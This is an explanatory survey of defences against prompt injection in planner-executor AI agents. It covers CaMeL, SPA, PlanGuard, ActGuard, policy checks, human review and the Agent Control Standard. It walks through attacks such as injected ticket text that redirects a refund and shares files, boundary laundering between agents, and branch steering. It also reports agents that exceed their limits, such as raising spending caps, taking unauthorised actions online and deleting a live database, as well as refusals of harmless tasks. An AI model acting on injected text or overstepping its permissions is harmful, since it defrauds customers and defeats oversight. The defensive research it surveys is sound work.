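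In the earlier version of this example, injected text removed the identity check, redirected the refund and gave the sender access to the customer's documents. Here the ticket may still contain a request for that access, but no step grants it, and the model that reads the ticket cannot add one. The identity check also stays in place. The refund is safe for a different reason. The plan takes the card from the order record, and if it had taken an account number from the ticket instead, the money would have gone to that account.

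A ReAct agent would open the ticket and then choose each remaining step with the ticket's text in its context, so the injected sentence could influence every choice. Del Rosario and colleagues describe plan-then-execute as fixing the control flow before the system reads any outside content. They call this control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security for keeping a running program on its permitted paths.

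The ticket still has some influence, because the executor chooses a branch of step 4 based on the sender's account of the damage. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Untrusted text can affect which of the planner's branches the executor takes, but it cannot create a new one. A customer who lies about how the screen broke may therefore get a refund without changing the plan, as they might by lying to a human clerk.

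The guarantee also depends on the executor. Del Rosario and colleagues note that it can be anything from a simple program to a full ReAct agent that works on one step at a time. A ReAct executor follows the fixed list of steps but chooses the tool calls within each one. Text in the order record could therefore mislead it during step 2, and the harm would depend on which tools it had for that step.

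### What a fixed plan leaves open

A plan with the right steps can still use the wrong values, as in the earlier example of the calendar entry that altered an email. Many ordinary tasks take values from outside the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, sorts the tasks in AgentDojo by how much the request leaves open. By its labels, which involved some judgement, the request specifies everything in 4 of the 16 banking tasks. In 11 others, it names the action but leaves a value for the agent to find. One of these asks for a refund to a stated account, with the amount to come from the transaction history. The last task tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions, so a planner that has not read the notice can only guess at the steps.

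Fixed plans also fail when the need for another step becomes clear only from a tool's result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that committing to a plan too early caused most of the additional failures in their tests. In some runs, an agent could not find data for the exact machine or dates requested, so it returned data for a similar machine or period. The parent agent continued with the substitute because its plan had no step to check for one.

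Planning first gives no protection against text that the planner reads before it plans, such as a request from a member of the public, a ticket that the company's software pastes into the request, or a hostile tool description. Girrens and Wang tested a mode of their SPA design that hides tool descriptions from the planner. A model predicts from the request alone which tools the job will need, the planner writes a plan for these imaginary tools, and a later stage matches each one to an installed tool. About three quarters of the runs failed at this matching stage. The agent completed 14.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 53.0 per cent when the planner could read the real descriptions. For now, a company would probably do better to review the descriptions of a small set of tools.

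### What replanning does to the guarantee

Plans also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired card or a missing order number. Del Rosario and colleagues see replanning as an advantage, since a planner that knows the whole objective can look for another way to reach it. But the guarantee does not cover steps the planner writes after reading outside text in a failure report. An outsider may be able to cause the failure, for instance by leaving the order number out of the ticket.

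SPA avoids this problem by never replanning. It calls the planner once per request, and if a tool fails or a check rejects the plan, the request fails. Girrens and Wang do not tell the planner why a check rejected its plan, because the planner could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed. CaMeL, an earlier design, does retry. Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose extension of CaMeL does not retry, cite Garby and colleagues' criticism that CaMeL's retries can leak information, since whether an attempt fails may depend on private data.

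A less drastic option is to write fallbacks into the original plan, such as sending the case to a staff member if the card has expired. The system could also report failures to the planner as codes from a fixed list. An outsider might still influence which code the planner received, but could not use it to deliver an instruction.

### CaMeL tracks where values came from

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025 to protect values as well as steps. It uses two models. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a short Python program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an order number, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

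For the laptop refund, the policy could require the destination account to come from the order record. If the planner had carelessly written a plan that used an account number from the ticket, the interpreter would have recorded the ticket as the source of that number, even after the quarantined model had extracted or reformatted it. The interpreter would then have blocked the refund without needing to recognise anything suspicious in the text. However, someone has to write such a policy for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the protection is only as good as those policies.

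Garby and colleagues also found that the tracking can miss how a choice in the program influences a value. For example, a program might set the refund to 640 euros, then reduce it to zero if the ticket says the customer dropped the laptop. If the ticket doesn't mention this, the amount stays at 640 and keeps its trusted label, even though the ticket's wording decided the outcome.

CaMeL's designers built it for a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained injected text, and a coordinating agent sent the summary in a message to a notification agent. The first two agents kept to their plans. But the notification agent treated the message as its user's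 request, so its privileged model read the injected text and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that a system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool cannot guarantee its control flow for every request, even if each agent can guarantee its own. The proof assumes that some request will make an agent pass a tool's result to another agent.

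The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-over into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the values. In the laptop example, the payments agent would receive an instruction to refund the supplied amount to the supplied card, with the amount and card number sent through a separate channel.

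Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all of the 12.9 per cent. They used no data policies in the tests, so the results show how well CaMeL protects steps, but not how well it protects values. One of the researchers, Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

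Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL against adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, given only the previous version's success rate each time. The attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8 per cent of the time on any of five models, and never in banking tasks. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0 per cent of the adapted ones.

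### PlanGuard compares actions with an isolated plan

PlanGuard, which Gong and Deng published in April 2026, leaves an ordinary agent in place and adds a separate planner to check it. The agent reads everything and chooses its steps as it goes. The isolated planner sees only the user's request and the tool definitions, and lists the actions that the request should need, each with a tool and its values. PlanGuard then compares every tool call with this list:

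- If the tool and the values match an entry, the call goes ahead.
- If the tool is not on the list, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is on the list but the values differ, a model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as a date in another format, or a change of purpose.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attack cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, using DeepSeek-V3.2. They told the test agent to obey any command in a tool's result, so that the model's own caution would not hide the defence's effect. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8 per cent to zero. Exact comparison alone also reduced it to zero, but raised false alarms in 27 per cent of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38 per cent in the other. Adding the model that judges differences cut these rates to about 1 and 3 per cent.

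The zero probably owes something to the benchmark's design, which has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably needed a tool that was not on the list. Wrong values in a call to a listed tool are harder to catch. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the isolated planner can predict a payment but not its recipient. The model that judges differences must then decide whether to allow the call. That model also reads the agent's stated reason for the call, which injected text may have influenced. Gong and Deng argue that this would be hard to exploit, but they did not test it.

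PlanGuard's list is also unordered, so under its published rules an agent could skip the identity check or issue the same approved refund twice without being blocked. CaMeL and SPA avoid this weakness because they run the plan itself. The PlanGuard study does not report how many user tasks the agent completed, so it is unclear how much PlanGuard hinders the agent beyond raising false alarms and adding two model calls.

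### SPA carries labels from one request to the next

SPA, from August 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Its planner can use only six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat steps for each item in a list. This limit lets ordinary software trace in advance which values and choices affect each action.

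SPA gives each value x two labels, C(x) for how confidential it is and I(x) for how far the system trusts it. A value computed from several others takes the highest C and the lowest I among them. If the labels form simple scales, a value may pass from a source s to a destination d only when

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d).

A payment tool might require inputs with high integrity (I). An account number from an email would have low integrity, so SPA would reject a plan that used it for a payment.

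SPA's labels also cover choices, which closes the gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. But the same rule can block legitimate work. In the laptop plan, the refund depends on the ticket's description of the damage, so the refund step inherits the ticket's low trust. A strict payment tool would reject it even though the amount and the card come from the order record. The company would have to relax the tool's requirement or add a step that raises trust after an explicit check, an option that Girrens and Wang leave to future systems.

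SPA keeps the labels on results it saves for later requests. A later planner sees a description of each result, such as its format and purpose, but not the content. In the example of the invoice retrieved on Monday and paid on Tuesday, the attacker's account number would still have its low-trust label on Tuesday, so SPA would reject the payment. An instruction hidden in the saved invoice would not reach Tuesday's planner either.

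Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attack cases. They also tested it on a version that splits each task into several linked requests. The planner could read the tool descriptions in these runs. The results are percentages.

| Test | Tracking of data flow | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| Single requests | On | 29.0 | 0.0 |
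| Linked requests | Off | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Linked requests | On | 35.3 | 0.2 |

The last 0.2 per cent consists of two runs that the benchmark scored as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. In the single-request test, tracking data flow stopped only four more attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. All four attacks targeted the same banking task, which Ma and colleagues list as following a landlord's notice.

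This comparison probably understates the benefit of tracking, which is most useful against false values. The attacks mostly tried to get the agent to follow an instruction, and planning first already prevents that. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that they did little to test saved results. They did not test an ordinary agent, so the study cannot show how many fewer tasks an agent completes when it plans first.

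### How much flexibility does the guarantee cost?

Supporters of these designs argue that no other kind of defence can guarantee anything. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that filters and safety training generally rely on what a model has learned, which can fail on a new attack. Ma and colleagues add that an attacker can see what a filter blocks and adapt, so the filter's designer is always reacting to new attacks. A defence based on a fixed plan does not depend on recognising attacks. However, its guarantee holds only if the request is trusted, the tool descriptions are honest and the interpreter has no serious bugs. Protecting values also requires correct policies.

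In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues accept that a design like CaMeL defeats the kind of attack they study, since the agent commits to its actions before it sees untrusted text. They object that such designs sacrifice the flexibility that makes agents useful. They do not measure this loss, but they know the approach well, since one of them, Tramèr, also co-wrote the CaMeL paper.

Other researchers have measured the loss for CaMeL. All figures in the table are percentages. The rows from Peters-Gill and colleagues are for CaMeL in each agent.

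| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL | Attack success rate with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
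| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues were clearly right about the smaller and older models, which lost between 25 and 51 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost much less, at 13 and 7 points. Fable 5's task figures leave out 52 harmless tasks it refused, possibly because the benchmark resembled an attack. With those counted as failures, its score fell from 69.1 to 53.6 per cent.

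Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models cope better with planning in advance. This is plausible, since such models should be better at anticipating what a tool will return, but the results are uneven. With CaMeL in each agent, Fable 5 dropped from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. GPT-4.1 dropped less, from 81.2 to 64.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 lost only about 5 points.

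Full protection would probably reduce task completion more than these figures suggest. On the AgentDojo adaptation, using multi-CaMeL to close the gap between agents lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate further, to 66.0 per cent. Data policies, which the researchers did not have in place, would block some additional actions.

Other forms of tracking may let agents complete more tasks. ROPE allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini completed 66.7 per cent of tasks with ROPE and 52.6 per cent with CaMeL, and 1.8 per cent of attacks succeeded in both cases. On GPT-4o-mini, however, 4.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against ROPE and none against CaMeL. Ma led the work on both ROPE and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

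The measured benefit is also shrinking as models improve. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so in that test adding CaMeL lowered performance by 13 points and stopped no additional attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger, adaptive attacker might still have succeeded. For a company that adopts the design, its guarantee is mainly protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a benchmark cannot measure the value of that protection.

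Some of the conflict is unavoidable, because no design can let a stranger's email decide what the agent does and also guarantee that it won't. The tasks that need the most flexibility are therefore also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues found that standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases when the request left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 43.3 per cent when the request specified everything.

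A fixed plan works well for a refund to the original card, because the planner can work out the steps from the request and take the values from the company's own records. It doesn't suit inbox handling, where the steps depend on what has arrived. A company could use fixed plans for payments and a more flexible agent for the inbox, provided that agent has no tools that move money and the payments planner never takes its output as a request.

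## What can stop an unsafe plan before it does harm?

Suppose the planner has written the altered plan for the laptop ticket, which refunds the wrong account and adds a step that shares the customer's documents. The company can still have ordinary software, another model or a member of staff check each step before it runs. It can also limit the executor's permissions and payments, and make some of the damage reversible.

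### Policy checks outside the model

A company whose agents handle refunds, permissions and deployments might place policy checks between the executor and its tools to enforce three rules:

- Refunds go only to the original payment method and only within a set limit.
- No agent may grant a role above that of the person who requested the task.
- No release goes out without a separate signature, which the agents cannot produce themselves.

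Software can apply the refund rule exactly. It allows a refund of amount a to destination d for order o only if

d = c(o) and a ≤ min(p(o) − r(o), L),

where c(o) is the card the buyer used, p(o) is the price paid, r(o) is the total already refunded on that order, and L is the company's limit. With a limit of 700 euros, this check blocks the injected refund because the bank account in the ticket is not c(o). It would allow 640 euros to the original card, but not a repeat of that refund, since p(o) − r(o) would then be zero.

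The rule works even if the ticket has misled every model in the system, because the rule doesn't use the ticket's wording as an input. An attacker can influence a and d through the planner, but the other values come from the company's order records and settings. The rule no longer protects against this if the executor can edit those records or raise the limit. In the Cornell Tech and Yale test, most of the models raised a user's spending cap.

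A rule can still permit harmful actions. The refund rule would let an injected plan refund every recent customer, as long as each payment went to the right card. The role rule would not have stopped the attack on ServiceNow's agents. An administrator had started the task, so making the attacker an administrator did not exceed the requester's own role. A stricter rule could require separate approval for every new administrator. The release rule must cover every route to users, including direct publication to npm, which is how the unauthorised Cline release reached them.

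Several permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one, as when ServiceNow's agents read a restricted ticket and then copied it into the attacker's ticket. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A check that examines one tool call at a time will miss such a sequence unless it also tracks where the data came from.

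These checks take almost no time to run. Microsoft (2026) says its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit enforces policies in under a millisecond. Writing good rules is much harder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that AgentSpec, which uses a language model to write rules, produced only about 71 per cent of the rules needed. Rules that are too strict also block useful work. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding Progent, which enforces permission rules on tool calls, cut the share of tasks a GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 46.7 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

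Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, also let users write rules in plain language. The agent's own model interprets these rules, and ordinary software does not enforce them. Wang, Li and Tian compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave. An injection that misleads the model may also defeat the rules.

### ActGuard

A second model can make judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether deleting certain files makes sense for a particular job. ActGuard, published in September 2026, adds this kind of review to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. Unlike a plan-then-execute design, it leaves the agent free to change course.

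At each step, the agent also predicts one to three tools that it is likely to need next. If it then chooses a different tool, ActGuard searches the earlier tool results for passages related to that choice and measures how much each one influenced it. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score for a passage s is

Δ(s) = ln(P(f) / P₋ₛ(f)) − ln(P(e) / P₋ₛ(e)),

where f is the chosen tool and e is the likeliest of the predicted ones. P is a tool's probability given the full history, and P₋ₛ is its probability with the passage hidden. A positive score means that the passage pushed the model towards the unexpected tool.

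Suppose ActGuard expects a support agent to look up an order, but the agent tries to share documents. Hiding one sentence of the ticket lowers the probability of sharing from 0.6 to 0.05 and raises the probability of looking up the order from 0.2 to 0.8. The sentence's score is ln 12 + ln 4, or about 3.9, so ActGuard passes the sentence to a second model, called the verifier.

If the agent chooses a tool it had predicted, ActGuard checks the values instead by searching for the passages that supplied the account number, address or command. The verifier reads the suspect passages together with the user's request, the proposed tool call and the earlier tool results. If it classifies a passage as an injection, ActGuard hides that passage and the agent chooses again.

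Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this mainly on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defence that removes every instruction does badly. The table gives percentages, and task completion was measured without an attack.

| Agent's model | Attack success rate without ActGuard | Attack success rate with ActGuard | Tasks completed without ActGuard | Tasks completed with ActGuard |
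|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 2.1 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 |

ActGuard greatly reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. CaMeL also stopped every attack on this benchmark, but the agent completed none of the tasks. The benefit of ActGuard was smaller for DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models at these tasks, because preventing the 30 attacks that had succeeded left the agent completing six fewer of the 60 tasks.

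Some of the improvement may come from ActGuard's standing instructions rather than the review. They also tell the agent to distrust outside text and to keep working until the task is finished, which might explain why Gemini completed so many more tasks. The researchers removed four parts of the method one at a time to measure their effects. Without value tracing, the attack success rate on the daily-life tasks rose from 3.0 to 24.5 per cent. They did not test the standing instructions this way.

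When ActGuard used GPT-5-mini as the verifier, about one in eight of the passages it flagged were harmless. With GPT-4o-mini, this rose to nearly one in three, and the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 47.5 to 24.0 per cent. A false alarm can lead ActGuard to hide information that the agent needs. ActGuard also roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds, and raised the cost of processing text by about a quarter.

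ActGuard would probably miss the fraudulent invoice that contains only a false account number, because its verifier is instructed to treat payment details in a bill as normal information. Comparing the number with a list of suppliers' accounts would still catch the invoice.

The method also assumes that the user's request contains no injected instructions. If the planner has already adopted an injected step, a verifier that receives only the planner's instruction could treat that step as something the user requested. The verifier would need the user's original request to detect the difference.

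### Reviewers that miss the same plans

Two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of unsafe plans together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they miss the same plans, they together miss 10 per cent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Reviewers that share the planner's model may share its mistakes, as Wang suspected in PlanFlip, so using a different model for each reviewer may help. But different models that read the same persuasive ticket can still make the same error. Giving the reviewers different information should make their errors less alike.

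Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews risky tool calls so that the user does not have to approve each one. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Injected text in a document therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a misled agent can't justify its decision to the reviewer. Anthropic also runs the reviewer when an agent delegates work to a subagent, because the task then looks like a request from the user.

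As a result, the reviewer loses some useful evidence. In the laptop example, it would receive the payment request and account number, but not the fact that the number came from the ticket. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, mostly because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

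Other tests have produced very different miss rates. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of risky actions in a test with 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code lets agents edit files within a project without review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that improvements cut the miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company. A company therefore can't assume that a miss rate from one kind of task applies to its own tasks.

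Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 per cent without it, so the test shows little about the reviewer. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's own model-based automatic review. The review stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but about three in ten still got through.

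### How carefully do people review requests?

A person asked to approve an action may have information that is not available to any model in the system, for instance that a colleague has already settled the claim by phone. But approval works only if the person reads the request and the request contains the information needed to judge the action.

Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers who were working with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how far the errors overlapped:

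| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands (11.0 per cent). Requiring the testers' approval as well would have reduced this to 110 (10.4 per cent). If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder than average for people too.

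The testers may have been less careful than employees working on their own systems, since they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found serious weaknesses in human review. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not explain enough, for example by showing the command to run a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both.

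People who try to check can also miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a plan is safe.

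An approval request for the laptop refund should show that the account number came from the ticket, that the buyer paid by card, and that the company may not be able to recover the money. Ordinary software should take these facts from the company's records, because a misled agent could write a reassuring summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries or deliberately wear reviewers down. The system must also run exactly the tool call that the person approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which the call that ran could differ from the one approved.

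Reviewers may be more careful when they are asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that requests five approvals with one that requests hundreds, and argues that the first can be safer because its reviewer still reads each request. Policy rules can handle routine cases so that people see only the unusual ones, but then no one sees an unsafe action that the rules have classed as routine.

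Users may also find whole plans easier to judge than single commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people do read plans. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that an approver must keep track of the plan, the agent's earlier actions and its current state, which existing interfaces do not make easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that reviewers who rely on agents for long enough may lose the skills they need to check them.

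### Limited permissions and caps

Limits on the executor's permissions can still stop an unsafe step that a check or a reviewer misses. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. An executor that can issue refunds but can't share files would fail at the step that gives the sender the customer's documents.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes what can happen when access is too broad. The UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public project. The test environment allowed more than the institute intended, so the agents did not have to escape it. An injected plan could exploit excess access in the same way, although these runs did not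 involve prompt injection.

Narrow permissions take work to set up and tend to widen over time. Wang, Li and Tian point out that users repeatedly choose to always allow an action, while products rarely offer a systematic way to narrow access again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work.

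Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use stolen access. SecureFlag recommends credentials that cover one task and expire soon afterwards. Such a credential would have been useless to the person who published the unauthorised Cline release, but it would not stop an executor from carrying out an injected step during the task.

Caps limit the damage from actions that the executor has permission to take. With a daily cap on total refunds, the maximum loss from refunds is the cap times the number of days until someone stops the attack. A 2,000-euro cap would limit the loss from a four-day attack to 8,000 euros. Detecting and stopping the attack in one day instead of four would reduce the maximum loss as much as cutting the cap to 500 euros, without delaying legitimate refunds on busy days. An attacker who takes 50 euros at a time may stay well below the cap and go unnoticed for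 much longer.

A rate limit restricts how many actions the executor can take in a given period, and a circuit breaker stops the executor when something looks wrong. SecureFlag recommends placing circuit breakers between the planner and the executor. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar safeguard. According to Anthropic, it stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, then asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

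### Staged release and undoing actions

Staged release limits how many people a bad deployment reaches. Suppose a company has 4,000 customers and releases each new version to 5 per cent of them a day before the rest. A version that crashes would affect 200 customers before staff withdrew it. Malicious code that quietly copies passwords might cause no visible problem on the first day and then reach everyone. Staged release also delays urgent security fixes, and an attacker who can publish directly to all users bypasses it.

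Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It can repair the company's own systems, but often not the effects outside them:

| Action | What the company can usually undo | What it may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | A payment that has not yet left the company | A payment that the recipient has withdrawn or moved |
| New role or file access | The access itself | Copies of anything the outsider has read |
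| Software release | The version that new users download | Installed copies and any passwords the software has stolen |
| Deleted record | Data in a recent backup | Changes since that backup |

An action can also become harder to undo over time. If the company removes an outsider's administrator role after a minute, little may have happened, but after a day the outsider may have created other accounts that still work once the role is gone. Staff need a log of what each agent did and which earlier instruction led to it, or they may reverse the original action and miss its consequences.

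The strongest checks belong on actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic follows this approach in auto mode, which never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. It lets agents edit project files without review because version control keeps earlier copies that can be restored. But restoring a settings file does not reverse what a server did while using the altered file. This may be one reason the exemption caused trouble in the test Machine Heart reports.

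Companies can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. A refund to a new account could wait 24 hours, and a deleted file could stay in a recovery folder for a month. The delay gives staff time to notice an attack, but only if someone reviews the pending actions. It also makes honest customers wait longer for their money.

### The Agent Control Standard

Companies often build these controls separately for each product. Microsoft says enforcement is now scattered across prompts, application code, filters and policy software. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to give these controls a common interface. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates its first public version to 27 May 2026. OWASP announced in September that the project had become part of its work. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

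Under ACS, an agent's software pauses at set points, called hooks, and sends details of the next action to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. The guardian can allow, deny or modify the action, ask about it, or defer the decision. For the laptop refund, it could compare the account in the proposed tool call with the order record and deny the payment.

The Agent Control Standard's draft conformance rules require hooks at the start and end of a session, when a user's message or another trigger arrives, before and after each tool call, and when the agent responds. They also require a linked record of events that makes later tampering detectable. Products can add features such as labels that record where each value came from.

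The required core of the draft Agent Control Standard leaves out two features that matter for planner injection. The first is labels that record where data came from. Without them, a guardian may be unable to detect that an account number came from a ticket. The second is a hook for when one agent starts another, which the draft only recommends. A guardian could use it to compare the planner's instruction with the user's request. The standard's launch announcement also mentions a hook for the move from planning to execution, but the draft lists none by that name.

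The Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies how a policy can take effect but leaves the policy itself to each company, so a guardian that allows every refund could still meet the standard. The project is also at an early stage. The current release is version 0.1, and a roadmap in its README lists an agent with working support for denying and modifying actions under version 3.

### How widely do companies use these controls?

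Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit the agent's scope, 15 could ask for approval during a task, and 14 supported policy rules. None labelled data by how much the system should trust it. None automatically checked actions against the user's original request either, though Claude Code's auto mode now does so by default for many users.

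These figures probably overstate how many systems have policy checks outside the model, because the 14 include products in which the model itself interprets the rules. Most of the systems the study names are coding tools, so it reveals little about agents that issue refunds. Nobody appears to have published a count of products that use ACS, although Fogel's company, Pillar Security, says it is adopting the standard.

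*Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises guidance that cybersecurity agencies in the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued in May 2026. The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, limiting agents' access and maintaining human oversight.

Users can weaken or turn off the controls a product offers. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely.
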